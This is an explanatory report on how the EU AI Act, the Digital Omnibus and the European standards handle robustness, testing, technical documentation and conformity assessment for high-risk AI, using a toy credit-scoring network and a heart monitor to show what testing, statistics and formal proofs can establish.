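# Robustness, testing and documentation of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act and assessment catalogues, and what formal verification can contribute

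## Background: high-risk AI, conformity assessment and the meaning of verification

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a general law on AI in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems largely unregulated, and places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or raises alarms in a hospital. A company that sells a high-risk system must make it robust, meaning that it maintains its performance when inputs or surroundings depart from normal conditions. The company must also test the system and keep a file that demonstrates compliance. The Act does not set a numerical threshold for robustness or prescribe a method for demonstrating it. European standards and assessment catalogues are meant to turn the robustness duty into requirements an examiner can check. Assessment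 catalogues are structured lists of risks, criteria and measures for examining an AI application.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards were late.

### Requirements, standards and conformity

The AI Act works like the EU's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada (2024) traces the Act's requirements to several strands of EU product safety law. Under these laws, the legislator sets essential requirements in general terms, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer shows before sale that the product conforms. For example, the law requires that toys for small children not pose a choking hazard, and under the standard, a loose part fails if it fits inside a small cylinder.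 There is no accepted equivalent test for the robustness of an AI system.

A harmonised standard is one that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in June 2021, and it drafts the standards for the AI Act. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and may publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once the reference is published, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, which have to show that a system they doubt does not conform. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to argue from the general wording of the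 law.

The Act's requirements draw heavily on the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019 by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had set up this group in June 2018, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines contain seven non-binding principles, including technical robustness and safety, and an assessment list that developers could use to examine their own systems. The list's pilot phase began in June 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*. Most regulators elsewhere stopped at recommendations of this kind, while the EU went on to binding rules, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act's preamble still refers to the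 seven principles (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, used the principles to sort the Act's duties and found that they needed four more headings: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. These four roughly correspond to what product law added to the ethical principles. The assessment catalogues, including the one from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, continue the approach of the 2019 assessment list.

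### Who does what

The Act divides the work among several parties, defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a bank or hospital.

Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its provider must put it through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this alone for some systems and with a notified body for others. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for such work. Once a system is on the market, a national market surveillance authority monitors it and can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. JTC 21 has no authority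 over individual products.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

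### A credit score and a heart monitor

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, or it may be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

Credit scoring takes the first route. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. According to Recital 58 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such systems are classed as high-risk because their scores determine people's access to money and to services like housing, electricity and telecommunications. The classification depends on the intended purpose, so software that sorts the same customers for marketing offers, or that only values the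 house behind a mortgage, falls outside this category. The Act exempts some listed systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, by internal control, without a notified body.

Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring model trained on ten years of loan records. A credit bureau might then record one missed payment twice, or an employer might report net income where the training records had gross income. In a recession, people with steady salaries might begin to default in patterns that the records do not contain. In each case the model still returns a score that looks as precise as before, but the bank may refuse someone who would have repaid or lend to someone who cannot repay. Wrongful refusals are especially hard to find afterwards, because the bank cannot observe whether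 a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

An example of the second route is a bedside heart monitor with a component that classifies the electrical signal from the patient's chest and sounds an alarm at a dangerous rhythm. Since the Omnibus, a component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent harm to people or property, or to make such harm less likely or less serious. The alarm component clearly does, while one that only lengthens battery life would not unless its failure could endanger someone. GMP Publishing's *Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-Based Medical Devices*, a summary of official guidance from 2025, confirms that a safety component makes for a high-risk system only if the device is also subject to third-party assessment. If it is, the manufacturer follows the procedure of medical-device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part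 of that examination. The notified body then examines both the AI system and the manufacturer's quality management, meaning how the company designs, tests and monitors what it sells.

Here the inputs change in more physical ways. An electrode works loose, the patient shivers, a pump by the bed adds electrical hum, or the hospital buys electrodes from another supplier. The patient may have a pacemaker, and the training recordings may have included few people with one. A patient can die within minutes of a missed alarm. Too many false alarms do harm more slowly, because nurses stop hurrying to respond.

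The monitor's legal position may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would keep AI medical devices within the Act's scope but exempt them from its direct high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could still set specific rules for them later. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery. The European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device regulations in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

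### What a neural network computes

Both systems may well contain a neural network, a model made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

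A toy credit model with two units is enough to see how this works. Let *x*₁ be the applicant's yearly income in tens of thousands of euros and *x*₂ the number of missed payments in the past year. The two units compute

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − 2*x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − 1)

and the score is *s* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. The bank lends if *s* is above zero.

An applicant with an income of €35,000 and one missed payment has *h*₁ = 1.5 and *h*₂ = 0, so the score is 1.5 and the bank lends. If the credit bureau enters that missed payment twice, *x*₂ becomes 2. The first unit drops to 0, the second rises to 1, and the score falls to −2, so the bank refuses. With two missed payments, raising the income from €35,000 to €40,000 does not change the score, because the first unit stays at 0. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and it can switch on or off at a threshold that nobody wrote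 down as a rule.

Anyone can follow this by hand with two units, but practical networks have at least thousands of weights, and often millions or billions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

This is why an examiner cannot judge a network by reading its code. In ordinary software, the rules are written in the code. If a bank's program refuses everyone with three missed payments, some line contains that condition, and a reviewer can find it and ask whether it is right. The program that runs a neural network is short and contains no such line. Much the same code can score loans or classify heartbeats, depending on the weights it loads, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. The Omnibus accordingly counts unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness among the risks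 inherent to AI systems. Retraining makes review harder still, because it can change every weight while the code stays the same.

The network is nevertheless a completely specified mathematical function, so mathematical proof can be applied to it. Every weight is recorded, and once training has ended, the same input always goes through the same calculations. Proofs are difficult because of the amount of arithmetic involved.

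### Four kinds of checking under one word

The word "verification" covers very different activities. The Act uses it for matching a person's face or fingerprint against a stored record ("biometric verification") and for "verifying the conformity" of a system through trials in real-world conditions. Software engineers often distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the user's needs. In machine learning and in the Act, however, validation data are used to tune a model during development. Many computer scientists use "verification" as shorthand for proof.

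Auditors use "verify" in its broadest sense, to mean checking that a requirement is met. Buscemi and colleagues use the word this way and divide the work into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which examine behaviour. They propose seven methods for robustness and safety, including a control that checks whether a human can take over when the system fails, and tests such as stress testing, attempted attacks and monitoring for changes in the data. None of the seven is a mathematical proof. For the toy credit model, an auditor might establish that the provider has a written procedure for correcting bureau errors and that somebody follows it, which is useful but does not show how the score behaves.

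Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what they should be. A tester who suspects that incomes are often slightly wrong could take the applicant above and try €34,000 and €36,000. The bank lends both times. If either test had failed, the tester would have found a fault and an input that reproduces it. The two passes don't show whether the system gives the right output for any other income.

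Statistical estimation replaces the chosen inputs with a random sample and infers a failure rate. The provider might draw 10,000 past applications, shift each income at random by up to 10%, and find that the decision flips in 20 of them. The estimated failure rate is then 0.2%, and the provider can calculate its margin of error. The estimate holds only for applicants and income errors like those in the sample, so it may be useless after a recession. It also does not identify the people whose decisions would flip.

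Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. If the same applicant, with one missed payment, has a true income anywhere within 10% of €35,000, then *x*₁ lies between 3.15 and 3.85, so *h*₁ lies between 1.15 and 1.85. The second unit does not depend on income and stays at 0. The score is therefore at least 1.15, and the bank lends whatever the exact income. This proves the same decision for about 700,000 incomes, counted in cents, without running the model on any of them. A computer could test every value of a single input, but if ten inputs could each be off by that much, there would be far too many combinations to test.

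The usefulness of the proof depends on the property it proves. Here the property covers errors in income but not a missed payment entered twice, which the earlier calculation showed changes the decision from approval to refusal. The proof also does not establish that lending to this applicant was a good decision. For the heart monitor, even stating the property is hard, because somebody would have to define in numbers which signals a shivering patient can produce.

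The entry "robustness verified" in a technical file could thus refer to any of the four, and an examiner has to ask which. From here on, "formal verification" and "proof" always mean mathematical proof, a "verifier" is a program that attempts one, and "assessment" or "checking" is what the auditor does.

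## What the AI Act requires on robustness, testing and documentation

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the level of robustness that a high-risk system must reach. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system, Article 11 to document the results, and Article 17 to organise the work properly. Article 43 determines who examines the evidence before sale. Papers based on the 2021 draft often cite other paragraph numbers because resilience to errors has since moved from paragraph 3 to paragraph 4 of Article 15, and the testing rules in Article 9 have also moved down one paragraph.

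### The level of robustness in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical level for any of the three. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no deadline for them and does not oblige providers to use them.

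The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. A hospital that buys the heart monitor should therefore find there the share of dangerous rhythms that the alarm catches. Article 13, on information for deployers, also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

Under the robustness requirement in Article 15(4), a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Examples are a loose electrode and a missed payment that the credit bureau enters twice. The provider must take technical and organisational measures against these, such as redundancy. The monitor could have a second, simpler alarm that relies on heart rate alone, or it could alert a nurse whenever the signal becomes unreadable. Neither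 measure makes the neural network itself more robust, but the duty applies to the whole system, so a provider can meet part of it with components outside the network.

If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also eliminate the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The Act calls such distortion a feedback loop. For example, a credit model that retrains on the bank's own loans receives repayment records only for applicants the bank accepted. If the model scores some group too low, the bank lends to few of its members and collects little data that could correct the mistake.

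Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. A system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must also address attacks that are specific to AI:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which targets a ready-made component used in training, such as a network that another company has already trained;
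- adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

The article adds "model flaws" to this list without defining them.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4, on robustness, as covering problems with unintentional causes and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering those with deliberate causes. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. Non-adversarial robustness, meaning stable performance under noise and changing data, corresponds to robustness in the Act, while adversarial robustness belongs mostly to cybersecurity.

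The wording of Article 15 largely supports this. Adversarial examples appear only in paragraph 5, while paragraph 4 concerns problems that "may occur". The drafting history also fits, since the 2019 ethics guidelines treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness and the Commission's 2021 draft moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still follows the older usage, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a remnant.

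Some cases fit neither paragraph well. To describe the attackers in paragraph 5, Nolte and colleagues quote the phrase "malicious third parties" from the Act's preamble, but the article's own word is "unauthorised". Suppose a loan applicant learns that splitting a debt between two banks raises the score, and does this before applying. The applicant acts on purpose, but the bank invited the application, so it is doubtful whether the applicant is an unauthorised third party. The data are also correct, so there is no obvious error or fault. A careful provider would still test for such behaviour.

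The two paragraphs also set different standards. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as defining what "appropriate" means for robustness. Since paragraph 5 only requires systems to be "resilient", they conclude that the robustness duty is stricter. They suggest that this may be because a provider has more control over errors and faults than over attackers.

The text allows this reading but also allows others. "As resilient as possible" can also limit the duty, because it excuses a provider who has done everything feasible. "Resilient" without a qualifier could mean a result the provider must achieve, although paragraph 5 goes on to require only technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The argument from control is also weak for the two example systems, since providers control neither a credit bureau's mistakes nor a patient's shivering.

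In practice the difference may be small. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that Article 9 allows some risk to remain. They add that the provider has to revisit the appropriate level regularly, because Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process.

### Measuring what the Act leaves undefined

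The Act does not define accuracy. In machine learning, the word usually means the share of outputs that are correct, but Article 15 refers to "relevant accuracy metrics", which leaves the choice of metric to the provider. This choice also affects robustness, which researchers often measure by comparing a model's accuracy on normal and disturbed inputs. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another.

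Suppose the monitor's manufacturer tests the network on 1,000 short recordings, of which 20 contain a dangerous rhythm. On clean signals the network finds 19 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, so it classifies 99.9% of the recordings correctly. With simulated shivering it finds only 10, again without false alarms. Its accuracy drops only to 99.0%, but the share of dangerous rhythms detected falls from 95% to 50%.

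"Consistently" is another open term. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, but the Act sets no acceptable level of variation. For example, small income errors might change one credit model's decision for 0.2% of applicants every month, while another model might have the same yearly average but reach 2% in the month when employers pay bonuses. Article 12 uses "lifetime" rather than "lifecycle", so it is also unclear whether "lifecycle" includes the design phase or only the years of use.

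Nolte and colleagues also address the gap between models, which most research examines, and systems, which the Act regulates. They interpret Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component separately and combine the results. This goes further than the text, which does not prescribe separate assessments. Paragraph 5 lists measures for training data, pre-trained components and inputs, but only "where appropriate". Combining results can also mislead. In a heart monitor, a filter that removes electrical hum and a network that classifies heartbeats may each pass their own tests even though the filter smooths away a detail that the network needs. The provider would still need to test the assembled monitor.

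The special rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning, but a fixed model's decisions can also change the population it later judges. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty of accuracy may then require the provider to act. They also note that Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity.

Nolte and colleagues look to technical standards and Commission guidelines for answers to most of these questions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, not how robust they must be. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), more guidelines meant to make compliance easier were to follow.

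### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Until standards or guidelines fill these gaps, the provider has to decide what level is appropriate through its risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run such a system throughout the AI system's lifecycle. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It must first change the design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, so the provider does in the first instance.

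Testing helps the provider choose risk management measures, and it must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act. The provider must test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose.

For the credit model, the metric could be the share of decisions that flip when recorded incomes are wrong by up to 10%, and the threshold could be 0.5%. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 decisions (0.2%) flipped, so the model would pass. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents the provider from seeing a rate of 0.9% and then deciding that 1% is good enough. The word "probabilistic" also implies that the legislator expected some failures, since a probabilistic threshold limits how often a system fails.

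Article 9 does not require the provider to get outside approval for the threshold, and it sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. If the provider tested 200 applications and no decision flipped, the observed rate would be zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, three times the threshold. The article does not specify whether the provider must compare the threshold with the observed rate or with this upper limit.

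The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A newborn's normal pulse would be abnormally fast in a resting adult, so the heart monitor's failure rate on adults is a poor guide to how its alarm would perform in a neonatal ward.

Tests may take place in real-world conditions, under a testing plan and the safeguards of Article 60. These rules originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended them to most AI in regulated products, including medical devices, though the trial rules in medical-device law still apply.

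### The technical file and quality management

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this. For a regulated product, one file covers both the AI Act and the product law.

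The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe its testing and validation procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. It must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also explain why the metrics suit the system, which would give an examiner grounds to object if the monitor's manufacturer reported only the 99.0%. Other entries cover the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and any trade-offs in the choice of technical solutions.

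The entry for the income test would describe the 10,000 past applications and the years they come from, how the provider shifted the incomes, the threshold and the result. Annex IV also calls for specifications of the input data, as appropriate. Here the provider could state that the model expects gross income and the range of incomes it is meant for. An examiner could then see that the test covered wrong incomes but not missed payments entered twice.

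Annex IV does not specify which disturbances to test or how many tests to run. A file can therefore contain every required entry and still document a weak test. The required signatures and dates make it harder to alter a result, but they do not show when the provider chose the threshold unless the provider records that too.

If a provider applies harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a list of them. Otherwise the provider has to describe in detail the "solutions adopted" to meet the requirements. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerns quality management, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). For now, providers therefore have to describe their solutions for robustness in detail.

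Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have written policies and procedures. These must cover, among other things, design control and "design verification", tests before, during and after development, data management, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The procedures must state how often the provider repeats its tests. Where standards do not cover a requirement, the provider must state how else it will comply.

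A bank or other financial institution that develops its own credit model fulfils most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. It must separately meet only the article's requirements on risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A software company that sells the same model to banks has to meet Article 17 in full, unless it is itself a financial institution subject to such governance rules. The exemption does not cover the tests under Article 9 or the file under Article 11.

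### Who examines the evidence

The conformity assessment procedure depends on the type of system. Article 43, in the European Commission's edition, covers the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus has rewritten the article's paragraph on regulated products.

| System | Procedure | Examiner before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Provider or notified body |
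| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | Annex VI | Provider |
| Regulated product, such as the heart monitor | Procedure under the product law, with parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| Machinery | Procedure under the Machinery Regulation | Depends on that regulation |

The Commission can itself adopt technical rules, called common specifications, in place of harmonised standards. As long as neither exists for robustness, providers of biometric systems must use a notified body.

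artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* contains the procedure of internal control. The provider checks that its quality management complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. For the credit model, then, the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough. An outside examiner may see the file only if a market surveillance authority requests it later. The Commission can move credit scoring and the other Annex III uses to the notified-body procedure, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

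Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies assess the provider's quality management and examine the technical file. Where relevant to the task, they receive full access to the training, validation and testing data. A notified body can require "further evidence" or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. The body examining the heart monitor could, for example, ask for recordings from patients with pacemakers. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

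Access to the trained model is more restricted. The notified body may see the model and its parameters, including the network's weights, only if the assessment requires it and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. Most tests need only inputs and outputs, so the restriction seldom hinders them.

Article 43 already made the access and testing powers part of the examination of regulated products. The Omnibus added the assessment of quality management under Article 17 and the periodic audits that go with it, during which the notified body may test the system again. The recital describes the change as a "technical correction", although it gives the notified body more to examine.

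Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when a product has a high-risk AI component. But they must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness. Until such standards or specifications exist, the option is of little use.

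### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15 or of Annexes IV, VI and VII. Its main effect on them is to postpone their application from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, on conformity assessment, but the provider's duty to undergo that assessment and the requirements to be assessed apply only from the new dates.

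Many systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A private lender could put a scoring model into service in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 15. For systems that public authorities are meant to use, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

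The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Machines should therefore still be subject to a robustness duty, but its wording does not exist yet. For products to which the high-risk requirements still apply directly, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit individual duties, including those in Articles 9, 11 and 15. This could reduce what the AI Act requires of the heart monitor even if the separate reform of medical-device law fails.

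The new definition of a safety component is narrower, but less so than the recitals suggest. According to the recitals, the term should exclude AI that serves only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or similar purposes. Article 6 now contains this exclusion, but the next paragraph reverses it for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The definition itself also retains this failure test.

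The Omnibus also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not extend to the robustness requirements, so the boundary that Nolte and colleagues draw between robustness and cybersecurity now matters in practice. The vendor of a scoring program might cover adversarial examples with a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, but would still need separate evidence that the program tolerates errors in a credit bureau's data. The manufacturer of the heart monitor cannot rely on such a declaration, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

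A similar rule already existed for certificates under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. Nolte and colleagues expect this rule to cause confusion because the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes accidental causes, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness.

The relief for smaller firms is mainly in paperwork. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already provide the technical documentation in simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown that category. The Commission must produce a form for this documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can now use simplified quality management, which was previously open only to microenterprises. Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. None of this lowers the robustness Article 15 requires or removes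 the tests under Article 9.

### Where a mathematical proof could enter

No article or annex of the Act names formal verification, but several provisions are broad enough to admit a proof as evidence. The Act defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether" a system fulfils the requirements (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 11 requires a file that demonstrates compliance, without restricting the method. A provider could present a proof in that file as one of the "solutions adopted" where no harmonised standard applies. A notified body could accept one as "further evidence" under Annex VII.

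"Design verification" in Article 17 is the Act's closest phrase to the technical term "formal verification". Engineers verify a design against its specification with reviews, calculations and tests. Both a proof about a neural network and an ordinary test would fit this description, so the phrase permits proofs but doesn't require them. This part of Article 17 may not apply to a bank that builds its own model, because the governance rules of financial law replace it.

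Article 9 is harder to satisfy with a proof. It requires providers to test their systems, and the Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before sale. The thresholds must also be probabilistic, but the proof about the applicant with an income of about €35,000 involved no probability. A provider could get closer to the required form by attempting a separate proof for each of the 10,000 past applications, reporting the share of proofs that succeeded, and comparing that share with a threshold set in advance. The result would still depend on how well those applications represent future ones, and the provider would still have to test the whole system.

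A proof is useful for Article 15 because it holds whatever the cause of an error. If the bank's decision stays the same for every income within 10% of the recorded one, it stays the same whether an employer made a mistake or the applicant lied. The same proof can therefore support a claim of robustness under paragraph 4 and of resistance to altered inputs under paragraph 5. It does not address poisoned training data or stolen information.

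A notified body that wants to repeat the provider's proof needs the network's weights, because the verifier calculates with them. The provider can hand them over voluntarily. If it withholds them to protect its trade secrets, Annex VII lets the notified body demand them only after it has exhausted other reasonable means, such as further tests.

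## The European and international standards meant to fill in the detail

The duties described so far still lack a harmonised standard, except for those on quality management. Accuracy and robustness are furthest behind. The drafting committee, JTC 21, opened separate projects for them only in August 2026.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, the procedure begins with a Commission request to one or more of the recognised standards organisations, which are free to decline it. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request for AI standards in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a bill. It replaced that request in June 2025 because the two organisations had reported significant delays and the wording had to match the final Act.

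Working groups of experts in JTC 21 then write a draft. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. These officials explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early, but they have no vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, have 12 weeks to comment and vote on it. Partner organisations may also comment. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 of them in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the consumer body ANEC. Normally the committee then revises the draft and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. They issue the approved text as a national standard, so the same document appears as "DIN EN" in Germany and "SRPS EN" in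 Serbia.

At this point the standard does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The Commission must assess whether it guarantees the level of protection the Act requires and follows the request. For the AI Act, the Commission uses its own staff for this assessment rather than outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts available at the time, and the Commission took this as confirmation that it had the necessary expertise.

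If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the Act. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission can also restrict a citation from the start. In an earlier decision on radio equipment, it found that one clause of a standard set performance criteria subjectively, without "objectively verifiable criteria and specified limits". It cited the standard but withheld the presumption of conformity from that clause where a manufacturer used the subjective criteria. A robustness standard that left everything to the provider's judgement could meet the same objection.

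### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects and lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. CEN and CENELEC must still keep these three consistent, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of all three together.

The request defines accuracy, which the Act leaves undefined, as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which it was designed. It treats statistical accuracy, the share of correct outputs, as only one possible metric. The standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to people. The heart monitor that classified 99.0% of recordings correctly but missed half of the dangerous rhythms would do poorly under this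 definition, because its task is to catch those rhythms.

The request's passage on robustness is two sentences long. JTC 21 must write specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)". The request adds no definition, metric or level, so the committee must decide for itself what "as resilient as possible" means.

Under the general rules for all ten subjects, each standard must, where applicable, contain methods for verification, validation and testing, along with "objectively verifiable criteria" for judging compliance. An annex must show which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act and name any requirements that the standard leaves out. JTC 21 may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause merely refers to another standard, so it can't fulfil the robustness request just by referring to an international document.

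The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or technically immature. The request therefore allows the committee to leave out proofs about neural networks if it considers them too immature, or to include them for some small networks if it considers them good practice there.

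The request does not call for a separate standard on the technical documentation required by Article 11, so CEN and CENELEC have to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

### Where the standards stand

EN 18286, the quality management standard, went through public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

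The other standards are at earlier stages. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Number | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft; German edition listed for January 2027 |
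| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) has to cover all of Article 9, including the duty to test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. It could therefore settle some of the questions about sample size and confidence that the Act leaves open.

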